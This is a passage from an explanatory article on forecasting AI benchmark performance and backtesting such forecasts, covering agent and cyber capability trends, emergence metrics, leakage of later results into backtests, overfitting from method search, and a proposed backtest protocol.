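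Even the preregistered formulas could be applied only to models that already existed, because they predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. Someone had to run Llama 3.1 405B on the other benchmarks before predicting how well it would subtract. The method is useful when the remaining test is expensive or dangerous, but a developer can't use it to predict what next year's model will do.

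To use the method for an unbuilt model, a forecaster would first have to predict the model's components, for example from its training compute. Components and compute are closely related within a family, but the slope differs a lot between families. Ten times the compute raised the first component by 0.52 for Llama 2 and by only 0.17 for Pythia. Pimpale and colleagues add that a forecast based on one family's slope would underestimate future scores because it doesn't account for better training methods in later families.

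Ruan and colleagues used the same approach for AI agents, models that act over many steps with tools. Developers hadn't disclosed the training compute of the strongest models, so they split the models by score and held out the top 10% on each of two agent benchmarks. On AgentBench, the held-out group included GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the error was 1.5 points. On AgentBoard, it included GPT-4, and the error was 6 points. With so few models held out, a small error could have been luck. When they held out the top 20% on AgentBench instead, the error rose to about 8 points and the forecasts were too low.

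### Forecasts of AI agents for January 2026

A forecast about a model that doesn't exist yet needs an input that is available in advance. Pimpale and colleagues compared two such inputs, training compute and release date. Their simplest methods fit a sigmoid directly from one of these inputs to a benchmark score. The others first use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability from the input, then use a sigmoid to convert that measure to a benchmark score. The two measures they tried were the first principal component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

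The backtest used the 38 models and expanding windows described earlier. It scored the complete methods only on frontier models, those that no earlier (or lower-compute) model had beaten. The root-mean-square errors for the six methods, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows:

| Intermediate measure | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
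| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The worst method had more than twice the error of the best. Most of its error probably came from predicting Chatbot Arena ratings from compute, since models' actual ratings predicted benchmark scores with an error of only 0.080. Few models counted as frontier models, so small differences in the table mean little.

Pimpale and colleagues made their real forecasts in February 2025, using release date and Chatbot Arena ratings. This method came second in the backtest, but nearly all frontier models had ratings, while many lacked published compute figures or a complete set of benchmark scores. The forecasts extended about 11 months ahead, whereas some of the backtest's windows covered only two months. The researchers acknowledge having little evidence about accuracy over longer periods. They had also tested the method mainly on question-and-answer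 benchmarks, not on agents.

They made forecasts for two levels of elicitation. "Low" means their own simple agent, with three tools and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. "High" means the best publicly reported result with any setup. The difference can be large. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with the simple agent and 62% with the best public one. OpenAI later found faulty tests for some of these issues.

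The outcomes for the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which scores a separate survey of human forecasters. The survey asked about the same three benchmarks, so its median forecast is a useful comparison. Cybench has 40 challenges from cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench has seven machine learning research tasks, scored so that 1 is the level of human experts.

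| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Survey median | Best result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 87%, about 6 points above Claude Opus 4.5's score of 80.9%. (Another passage in the paper gives the forecast as 85%, which would make it about 4 points too high.) In the model's system card, Anthropic reports the 80.9% as an average over five trials without extended reasoning, and lists 77.9% for the best version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

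The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low. The error would be larger if measured against Anthropic's own result for Opus 4.5, an 89% success rate reproduced on a web page titled *Cybench*, but that result covers only 35 of the 40 challenges. The rate on all 40 would be between 78% and 90%, depending on how the model would have done on the other five, so Anthropic's result is compatible with the 82% in the table.

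The RE-Bench comparison is less fair. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 0.73 from results that testers obtained with little elicitation effort, and they warned that the forecast might be too conservative. The survey counted the best result from almost any setup, and the rules of *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a prediction-market question based on the survey, permit tools, scaffolding and other elicitation techniques. The gap between 0.73 and 1.13 therefore partly reflects a difference in elicitation effort.

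Testing the low-elicitation forecasts for the other two benchmarks requires results from a similarly plain agent. Developers' headline scores come from other setups, so Opus 4.5's score of 80.9% doesn't show that the 54% forecast was wrong.

Assuming no change from the survey's starting scores would have given forecasts 26 points too low on SWE-bench Verified and 47 points too low on Cybench. Both published forecasts were much better. But in December 2024, two months before Pimpale and colleagues published, OpenAI had announced that its o3 model scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Using that score as the forecast would have given an error of 9 points, only about 3 points more than theirs. The curves and the survey's median were about equally accurate on these two benchmarks, and the median was almost exactly right on RE-Bench.

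Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would reach certain scores, with 95% ranges. They expected an RE-Bench score of 1 around December 2026, with a range from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached it by the end of 2025, about a year early but within the nearly eight-year range. For a Cybench score of 90% with high elicitation, they expected December 2026, with a range starting in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a perfect score on the 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges that Anthropic used. Even if it had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5% on the full set, so it probably reached 90% before the range began.

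The researchers fitted nearly all their curves to models that had improved mainly through pretraining, and they had warned that reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 might progress faster. The results on Cybench and RE-Bench are consistent with that warning, but progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than forecast.

Human forecasters were also wrong in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that staff member Jonas Vollmer came tenth of 413 participants in AI Digest's survey but overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Two of his colleagues, who also ranked highly, overestimated progress on RE-Bench. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* notes that people who answered after the o3 announcement generally expected faster progress.

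The survey's most accurate median forecast was for FrontierMath, where the best score was only 2% when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. However, o3 scored 24% while the survey was still running, and about two-thirds of the participants answered after that announcement, when they could already see that scores had begun to rise.

### Cyber trends overtaken in 2026

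AISI measures progress in cyber ability by time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

When such a trend is extended into the future, small differences in the doubling time soon produce large differences in the forecast. AISI's November 2025 estimate of 8 months implies 2.8-fold growth in a year, while its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months implies 5.9-fold growth. To see how much the February estimate depended on any one model, AISI refitted the trend with each model left out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

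This check shows that the past trend was stable, but it doesn't test whether the trend predicts later models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend, so a forecaster who had used the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months as the error bar for a forecast would have been badly misled.

By a rough calculation, progress ran well over a year ahead of the forecast. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 8 hours takes 4.9 doublings, or about 23 months at one doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview followed Sonnet 4.5 by roughly half a year and completed all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend, and six tasks are few, but neither is likely to explain a gap that large.

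It is unclear exactly how far the two models exceeded the trend, because they solved almost every task in the test. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and there are no harder ones to show where the models start to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare results over time. Without this limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon.

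AISI never presented its trend as a prediction, and it says it is too early to tell whether progress has permanently accelerated. Using data on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, it estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. This small change is only weak evidence that the old trend still holds, because adding one model to the end of a long series changes the fitted doubling time very little.

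On AISI's 32-step network attack, the average number of steps completed rose while the completion rate was still zero, which was a different kind of warning. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that, according to AISI, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

But the average was a poor guide to when the first complete attack would happen. Mythos Preview averaged only 22 of the 32 steps, yet finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. If both figures come from the same ten attempts, the seven incomplete ones averaged about 18 steps, not much better than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Anyone waiting for the average to approach 32 would have been too late. The furthest point reached in any attempt is a better warning sign, because a single complete attempt is enough for a first success.

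A forecast about the next release can miss improvements that come before it. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed AISI's second simulation, which the first version had failed. AISI published the two results a month apart, and concludes that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new model release. Forecasters who predict that "the current model" will fail therefore have to specify the checkpoint.

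### Probabilities from experts

Forecasting tournaments sometimes test forecasts of a first success directly, because participants give probabilities for events years before they can happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament whose participants included experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments. One question asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

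AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%. For the results on three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters' probabilities ranged from 7% to 20%, and the experts' from 21% to 44%. Across all four outcomes, the superforecasters' probabilities averaged 9.7% and the experts' 24.6%.

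By the log score, the Olympiad forecasts were serious but not disastrous errors, with penalties of 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.7. Neither group's forecast reached 10%, the level at which preparing is worthwhile if a missed success is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

Four questions are a small sample, and they aren't independent, since a general acceleration in AI would affect all of them. The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The experts did somewhat better than the superforecasters on AI, giving the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability.

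### Benchmarks that left the floor within months

Scores on two recent benchmarks, FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, rose so quickly that a forecaster had little time to learn from the first successes. None of the published forecasts described above covers either. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, after the survey's participants had answered, and ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026. Simple baseline forecasts are easy to test on both, but only in hindsight.

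When Tier 4 launched, the best model scored about 5%. If every later model had solved the same share of the remaining problems as GPT-5.2 Pro (4 of 35), reducing 30 unsolved problems to one would have taken about 28 more models. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. By then, Epoch AI had corrected faulty problems and reduced the set to 43, which may explain some of the difference from that projection but can't explain most of it.

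ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 3 September.

In March, a forecaster had scores from only one point in time, so there was no trend to extend. By late July there were two points. A sigmoid fitted to them, using the dates of the scores, predicts between 60% and 68% for 3 September, depending on the exact day in March. This agrees well with Astra's score of 63%, though two points and one test are weak evidence for the curve. Astra also scored 99.9% that day with a different setup, which used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The same forecast would have been more than 30 points too low for that result.

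## How knowledge of later results enters a backtest

Nobody published the two-point forecast for ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. Anyone who calculates it now already knows Astra's score and could have tried another curve if the sigmoid had missed. This is an example of leakage, in which information that was not available at the forecast date enters a backtest. Leakage usually makes a method look more accurate than it would have been at the time.

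*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, distinguishes feature leakage, in which a forecaster uses data that weren't available at the forecast date, from parametric leakage, in which a language model's weights contain the answers. Researchers can also leak information through their choice of tasks, metrics and methods. This is harder to detect because every number in the fit may come from before the cutoff.

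### Tasks that a later model solved

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks you to predict whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. If the question has been settled by 2035, the answer must be yes, because nobody could confirm a "no" until 2040. The paper reports similar questions in published tests of language models as forecasters. One set contained only questions settled by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could be in the set only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in this set gave away their answers in this way, as did at least 10% in another set.

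Knowledge of later results also enters a backtest of forecasts of when a model will first solve a task if the researcher picks tasks because a later model solved them. Snell and colleagues chose their four benchmarks this way because they needed a known emergence point to compare with each forecast.

The false-alarm rate is the share of tasks that stayed unsolved but that the method predicted would be solved, out of all tasks that stayed unsolved. A test that includes only solved tasks can't measure this rate, because it would be zero divided by zero. In the earlier example, the next model solved four of the 100 tasks. The selective forecaster predicted success on 20, including three of those four. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 17 out of 96, or 18%, and 85% of its predictions of success were wrong. A researcher who tested the same forecasts only on the four solved tasks would have counted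 three predictions of success, all correct.

Unsolved tasks can also disappear from the data without anyone meaning to remove them. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes in early 2025. Journalists stop writing about it, so a researcher who later generates questions from news articles is unlikely to ask about its revenue that autumn, although that would have been a reasonable question in 2024. Similarly, a benchmark's maintainers may drop a task that no model has solved, because it looks faulty or doesn't help rank models.

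Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which researchers could check every possible answer by the time of the test. Questions about when a model will first solve a task therefore need a deadline. Researchers can score "Will any model released by June 2025 solve this task?" whether or not a model solves it, but they can score "When will a model first solve it?" only for tasks that some model has solved. Researchers should then list every task that all models had failed at the cutoff, and test on the whole list or a random sample.

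Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, use a similar rule for world events. For scheduled events, their software selects data releases from calendars published before the forecast date and sets each question's threshold from earlier values. One question asks whether the UK's next growth figure will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. But they acknowledge that some questions in their first release were written with the outcomes visible.

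### The dispute about metrics

The choice of metric can also leak information about later results into a backtest. It is central to a dispute about whether sudden first successes are real. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the abruptness usually comes from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose, as in Hu and colleagues' derivation, that the chance *p* of getting one token right rises smoothly as models grow. If the researcher gives credit for an *L*-token answer only when every token is right, the score is about *p*ᴸ. If the researcher instead counts wrong tokens, the expected number is about *L*(1 − *p*). The table shows both measures for a five-token answer.

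| Chance of getting one token right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.1% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount at each step, while the share of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would have a 78% chance of scoring zero. The formula assumes that each token is right or wrong independently of the others. Schaeffer and colleagues admit this is untrue but find that the formula gives curves of about the right shape.

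They tested this on four sizes of GPT-3 with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the reference answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first.

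Berti and colleagues dispute both the metric and the evidence. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also note that the accuracy curves look smooth on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. For part of the BIG-Bench analysis, a task counted as emergent only if the range of its scores was more than 100 times the typical step between neighbouring models. A task with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count, because its range is only 8.5 times the typical step.

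Other researchers found jumps that persisted under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark, and the jumps remained when they used the Brier score or the probability given to the correct option. Snell and colleagues report the same for probability-based scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues on how models learn facts, in which even the loss showed sharp transitions.

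Du and colleagues add that a smooth metric can improve even when a model has learned nothing useful. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, a model that always assigns 100% probability to option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, summed over the options. A model that always assigns 25% to each option scores 0.75. Neither model's probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but a researcher who saw the score fall this way might conclude that the ability was developing steadily.

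Zhao and colleagues' work on random seeds partly reconciles sudden jumps with gradual change. The share of successful seeds rises smoothly with model size, but a single series of models can still show a jump. Berti and colleagues add that the split between successes and failures remained visible under a continuous metric.

Sun and Wang found no sharp transitions on any of twelve benchmarks across several thousand public models. But averaging over so many designs would blur jumps that happen at different model sizes, so the result is weak evidence about any one model family.

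The metric argument explains many zeros but doesn't solve the forecasting problem. A user of AISI's network simulation wants to know whether a model can finish the attack, and Snell and colleagues note that the metrics that matter to policymakers are often all-or-nothing. A smooth metric is useful only if the forecaster can identify it before a complete success happens and can convert it into the chance of one.

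Knowledge of later results can enter a backtest through the choice of metric. BIG-Bench alone uses 39 preferred metrics. A researcher who knows the large models' results can try several, find one on which the small models' trend happens to predict those results, and present it as the natural choice. If each of five metrics had an independent 20% chance of extrapolating well by luck, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did.

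A researcher can keep later results from influencing the choice of metric by making that choice in a smaller backtest that uses only models below the cutoff. They hold out the strongest of these models, find which metric gives the best predictions of them from the weaker ones, and use that metric in the real test. If there are no complete successes below the cutoff, the smaller backtest can show which partial score follows a trend, but not how that score relates to complete success.

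### Trying many variants of a method

A researcher who tunes a method on the test tasks is partly fitting the results the method is supposed to predict. Even three curve shapes, two cutoffs and two ways of weighting the data make twelve variants of a method to choose from.

Suppose that each variant has even odds of passing on each of four tasks. A single variant passes all four with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6%. The chance that at least one of twelve independent variants does so is

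1 − (15/16)¹² = 54%.

A researcher who reports only the best variant of a method could have a perfect record more often than not, even if the method is no better than a coin toss.

Real variants are usually similar to one another, which lowers the chance that at least one of the twelve passes all four tasks. If all twelve always gave the same result, that chance would fall back to 6%. Similarity between tasks raises it, to over 99.9% if the variants are independent and each always passes either all four tasks or none. Tasks tested on the same held-out models tend to be related in this way, because one unusually strong model can lead to early success on all of them.

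The search also weakens a perfect record as evidence. A method with a 90% chance of passing each task would pass all four 66% of the time, about ten times as often as the coin toss, so four passes by a method fixed in advance are fairly strong evidence that it does better than chance. With twelve independent variants to choose from, the good method would almost certainly produce a perfect record, but the coin toss would also produce one 54% of the time, which reduces the ratio from about ten to less than two.

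Such choices can be reasonable, as when Ruan and colleagues lowered their cutoff for arithmetic after seeing the scores, or when Snell and colleagues used their test benchmarks to compare ways of fitting. Both groups published the alternatives, so readers can see how much the choices mattered.

The choice of curve can bring knowledge of later results into a backtest even when the researcher tries only one curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single ability score. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. A forecaster in June 2024 could have drawn a line through GPT-4 (126) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and predicted about 133 for August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150. A line that starts from o1-mini in September 2024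 and rises by 14 points a year gives 149, but a forecaster in June couldn't have known when the trend would change or how steep it would become.

Financial researchers have studied this problem for decades, because it is easy to test thousands of trading rules on the same past prices. In 2000, the econometrician Halbert White proposed a "reality check" that compares the best rule's performance with what the best of many useless rules would achieve by chance.

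1. Calculate how much each variant beats a simple baseline in each test case, and record the best variant's average gain.
2. Subtract each variant's average gain from its results, so that no variant has any advantage left.
3. Draw many random resamples of the test cases, and record the best average gain in each.
4. Find how often the best gain in a resample is at least as large as the real one.

If that happens often, the winning variant may just have been lucky. The check accounts for similarity between variants because each resample uses the same cases for all of them. But it requires the results of every variant, including abandoned ones, and four tasks are far too few for it to be reliable.

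David Bailey and colleagues proposed a related measure, the probability of backtest overfitting. The researcher divides the test data into blocks, picks the variant that does best on half of the blocks, and ranks it against the other variants on the remaining half. They repeat this for every way of choosing the halves. The probability of overfitting is the share of repetitions in which the chosen variant ranks in the bottom half of the variants. With four tasks as the blocks, there are only six ways to choose two of them.

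Paleka and colleagues cite this work when they recommend several separate test periods. They stress that the forecast date must change as well as the questions, because otherwise a single event, such as a presidential election, can affect the results in every period. The arrival of reasoning models could affect AI backtests in the same way, so adding tasks with the same cutoff would not replace a test with a different cutoff.

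### Scores revised after the cutoff

Historical data can change after it is first published. Paleka and colleagues mention Enron, the American energy company, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer contain the original figures, so a backtest that uses those databases gives a simulated investor in 2000 information that nobody outside the company had.

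AI ratings can change even when nobody has found an error. Chatbot Arena calculates its ratings from votes between pairs of models. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their votes, which puts A about 70 points ahead. Later, a new model C beats each of them 80% of the time, which suggests that A and B are equally good. If all three ratings are fitted together, with an equal number of votes for each pair, A's lead shrinks to about 53 points, although no vote between A and B has changed. A backtest of a method that uses these ratings, like Pimpale and colleagues', therefore needs the ratings as they stood at the cutoff.

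Revisions can also be harmless. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's index put GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1 at 142.3, and a table that includes models from August 2026 puts them at 126.2 and 142.7. The gap is 16.5 points in both. In the newer table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have exactly 130 and 150 points and no error ranges, so they appear to fix the scale. Moving or stretching the scale doesn't affect a forecast from a straight line or sigmoid, because the fit adjusts to it. Changes in the relative spacing between models do affect the forecast, and these can be larger for weak models, whose scores are less certain. For instance, the 90% range for Cerebras-GPT-13B runs from 68 to 91.

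In March 2026, METR corrected its time horizons, reducing recent models' values by up to 20%. At METR's January estimate of an 89-day doubling time, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress. That difference would hardly matter for a forecast several years ahead, but it could affect whether a forecast for the next model passes a strict test.

Corrections to tasks, such as those Epoch AI made to FrontierMath, can matter more than corrections to scores. If a benchmark has the wrong reference answer, a model that solves the problem gets no credit, and fixing the answer can create a "first success" without any change in ability. In a February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 issues, OpenAI examined 138 that models often failed. At least 59% of the 138, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A forecast of success on one of these issues could be counted as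 a false alarm because of a bad test.

The researcher should fit the method to the data as published at the cutoff, errors included, because a forecaster at the time would have had nothing better. The held-out results should come from the most accurate version of the data now available. If the scale has changed since the cutoff, the researcher should convert the forecast to the scale of the held-out results. If tasks were later corrected or removed, the researcher should report the result both with and without them.

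### Difficulty estimates for unsolved tasks

Forecasters sometimes predict success on a task from an estimate of its difficulty. Item response theory uses the earlier formula σ(*θ* − *b*) for the chance of success, where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. If every model has failed the task, the best-fitting difficulty is infinite, because the failures become more probable as *b* rises. A sigmoid fitted to zeros has the same problem.

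In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the theory to 192 models' responses on eight safety benchmarks. They first removed every item on which all the models got the same result, including items too hard for any of them. This makes sense when the aim is to shorten a test, as theirs was. But in a backtest of first successes, it would reveal later results, because if every model below the cutoff failed a task that is still in the data, some held-out model must have solved it.

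A prior, an assumption about which difficulties are plausible, can make the estimate finite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use priors because fits to so few models are otherwise unstable. But for a task that nobody has solved, the prior largely determines the estimate. Suppose that ten models with ability 0 each fail a task once. Under a normal prior with mean 0, the most probable difficulty is 1.6 if the standard deviation is 1 and 3.3 if it is 3. From the same ten failures, a new model with ability 2 is therefore forecast to have a 59% chance of success under the narrower prior and 22% under the wider one.

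Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, forecast benchmark scores from training compute. They estimate each question's difficulty once from existing models' responses, then assume that a model's ability rises linearly with the logarithm of its compute. If a researcher backtested this method with difficulties estimated from all models, including the held-out ones, the held-out results would influence the forecast. For example, a question that only the strongest model solved would get a finite difficulty, which would indicate roughly how much ability the question takes.

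Their method can also avoid this by using the probability that a model gives to the correct option, instead of marking each response right or wrong. This probability still varies when every model picks the wrong option. In simulations, two models were enough for reliable estimates, while right-or-wrong marking needed 30 to 60 times as many. The simulated probabilities had very little noise, so real data may require more models. A researcher could therefore estimate difficulties using only the models below the cutoff. This works for multiple-choice questions, but not for a long task such as a network attack, which has no single correct option.

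If no model had solved a task by the cutoff, a finite difficulty estimate for that task must come from a prior, from a richer signal than success or failure, or from later models. Researchers should state which source they used and, if it was a prior, repeat the forecast with other reasonable priors.

### Answers in the training data

A model can also score above the floor because the benchmark's questions and answers were in its training data. If a fifth of them were, the model could score 20% from memorization alone. If the model is held out, the backtest records a first success and counts the failure to predict it as a forecasting error. If the model is in the fit, the curve starts to rise too early. OpenAI's SWE-bench audit found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data.

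A developer can also train a model on practice problems similar to the test, without using the test questions themselves. This makes the model better at the task, but anyone who fits a curve to compute will wrongly attribute the improvement to scale. Evaluators can check for this by finetuning all the models on the same practice problems before comparing them. If the older models catch up, practice explains the difference. Contamination, where the test questions get into the training data, is easier to prevent than to detect. Test makers can keep the questions private or write new ones after the models are trained.

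The problem is worse when a language model makes the forecast. A researcher might ask it to imagine that it is early 2024 and estimate when AI will reach medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If its training data runs to 2026, its answer may come from that data rather than from a forecast. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes the same problem in economics, where a model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 can predict rising inflation without inferring it from a central bank's 2021 statement.

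A model may know about events after its stated training cutoff, so the cutoff is not a reliable safeguard. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 by asking it when President Biden had met President Xi that year. It reported no such meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, though they note that it could have guessed from earlier news about a possible visit. They recommend leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the forecast date, or treating the model's release date as the cutoff.

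Even if a model's training data doesn't include the outcome, it may include people's predictions. Users of the prediction market Manifold had been betting on and discussing an AI medal at the Olympiad since May 2023. A language model that matches the market's accuracy may be reproducing market prices from its training data.

Search tools can also let later knowledge into a backtest, because web pages change after publication and search engines use later knowledge to rank old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020 and got results about American politics, an association that became strong only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Wang and colleagues had a language model screen each page for later information without seeing the question or its answer, and it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When they reviewed 3,087 pages more carefully, they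 found 14 that had passed but seemed to disclose later information.

They also compared the screened web with an archive of pages captured before the forecast date, which can't contain later news. Models improved about four-fifths as much with the archive alone as with both sources together, so leaked pages can't explain most of the improvement. Without search, the best model scored 55 on a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 50. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that none of the models knew the outcomes. But *Reading or Remembering?* warns that a comparison with chance assumes that a model with no knowledge of the outcome guesses at random. A score slightly above chance could therefore reflect good judgement, a little memory or both. The paper proposes instead comparing versions of one model trained on text up to successive dates, and checking whether each does better on outcomes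 that its training data could have included.

### A protocol for a backtest

The following steps would close most of these routes for a backtest of first successes.

1. **Date the data.** Save the scores, ratings, task lists and compute estimates as published at the cutoff. Where only a later version survives, record what has changed. Estimate abilities and difficulties from models below the cutoff only.
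2. **Freeze the method.** Choose the metric, curve, priors and other settings using earlier cutoffs or separate practice tasks. Then publish the code with a time stamp, along with the threshold for success, the elicitation budget, the baselines and the scoring rule.
3. **Sample the tasks blind.** List every task that all models below the cutoff failed, and let a random procedure choose from the list. Neither the selection nor any later cleaning should depend on whether a held-out model succeeded. Set the same deadline for every task.
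4. **Score once.** Run the frozen method on the held-out results a single time. If a bug makes a second run necessary, publish both results. A method that someone changes after seeing its score needs new tasks or a new cutoff for its next test.
5. **Report all the variants.** Include the ones that were abandoned, with their results on the practice tasks, so that readers can judge how extensive the search was.

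The person who designs the method will still know, at least roughly, how AI has developed since the cutoff. Someone designing a method in 2026 knows that reasoning models arrived in 2024 and may favour curves that allow for sudden acceleration. No date filter can remove that knowledge, but the designer can also run the frozen method on today's unsolved tasks and publish the results as preregistered forecasts along with the backtest.

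## How often published methods pass

A backtest that follows this protocol gives a trustworthy score, but someone still has to decide whether the score is good enough. Published forecasts have passed because the error was below a set limit, the curve fitted well, the right share of results fell inside the forecast's range, or the method beat a baseline. A forecast can meet one of these criteria and fail another, so passes from different papers can't simply be added up.

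### Passing by one criterion and failing by another

Snell and colleagues' forecast for MMLU passed because it came within 0.1 nats of the actual emergence point. It would have failed a coverage test, because that point lay outside the forecast's 90% range.

Howe's forecasts of when induction would appear in small models had the same rank correlation with the actual times as those of a much simpler rule, which is triggered when the training loss falls below a threshold. But the simpler rule gave a median warning of 50 training steps, compared with 975 for Howe's, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. Howe had preregistered rank correlation as the measure for comparing them, and reports the tie as a failed prediction.

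A rule can also predict every success and still raise too many false alarms. Howe trained 15 control models that could not acquire induction, 10 because their training text contained no repetition and 5 because they had only one layer. The rule raised no false alarms on these models. But when Howe designed an artificial language in which the precursor is useful on its own, the rule raised a false alarm on all 10 control models. A stricter rule that requires two signals at once raised none in either language.

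When passing means beating a baseline, the result depends heavily on which baseline is used. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extend a model's accuracy curve from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network clearly beat a logistic curve, with a mean error of 1.99% against 3.56% across 66 tasks, but mean error is a poor measure of how well a method predicts first successes.

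### Forecasts of loss

The largest set of backtests concerns loss. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected results for 485 models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. In each family they held out the models with the most parameters and predicted their loss from the smaller ones. The best relative error they typically obtained was about 4%. They don't think anyone should expect better, since changing only the random seed can alter the loss by up to 3.5%. A baseline that assumed no improvement over the best model used in the fit was off by 18% on average.

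A 4% error in loss is small for someone choosing between training methods, but it matters more for predicting emergence. At a loss of 1.8 nats, it equals 0.07 nats, or most of Snell and colleagues' tolerance of 0.1 nats. At LLaMA 2's rate of improvement, lowering the loss by 0.07 nats takes about 1.9 times as much compute. A forecaster predicting which future model will reach the emergence point has to add this error to the error in the emergence point itself.

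Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poor tuning of settings such as the learning rate led other researchers to conclude that scaling laws from models with fewer than about 100 million parameters are unreliable. They fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 to 134 million for validation, and tested the curves on models with 268 million. The test models were about eight times the size of the largest fitted model, which means roughly 60 times the compute if the training data grow in proportion.

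With 4 or 16 combinations of settings tried at each size, no usable law appeared. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. The share of combinations that came close to the best achievable loss rose from 8% at 4 million parameters to 28% at 134 million.

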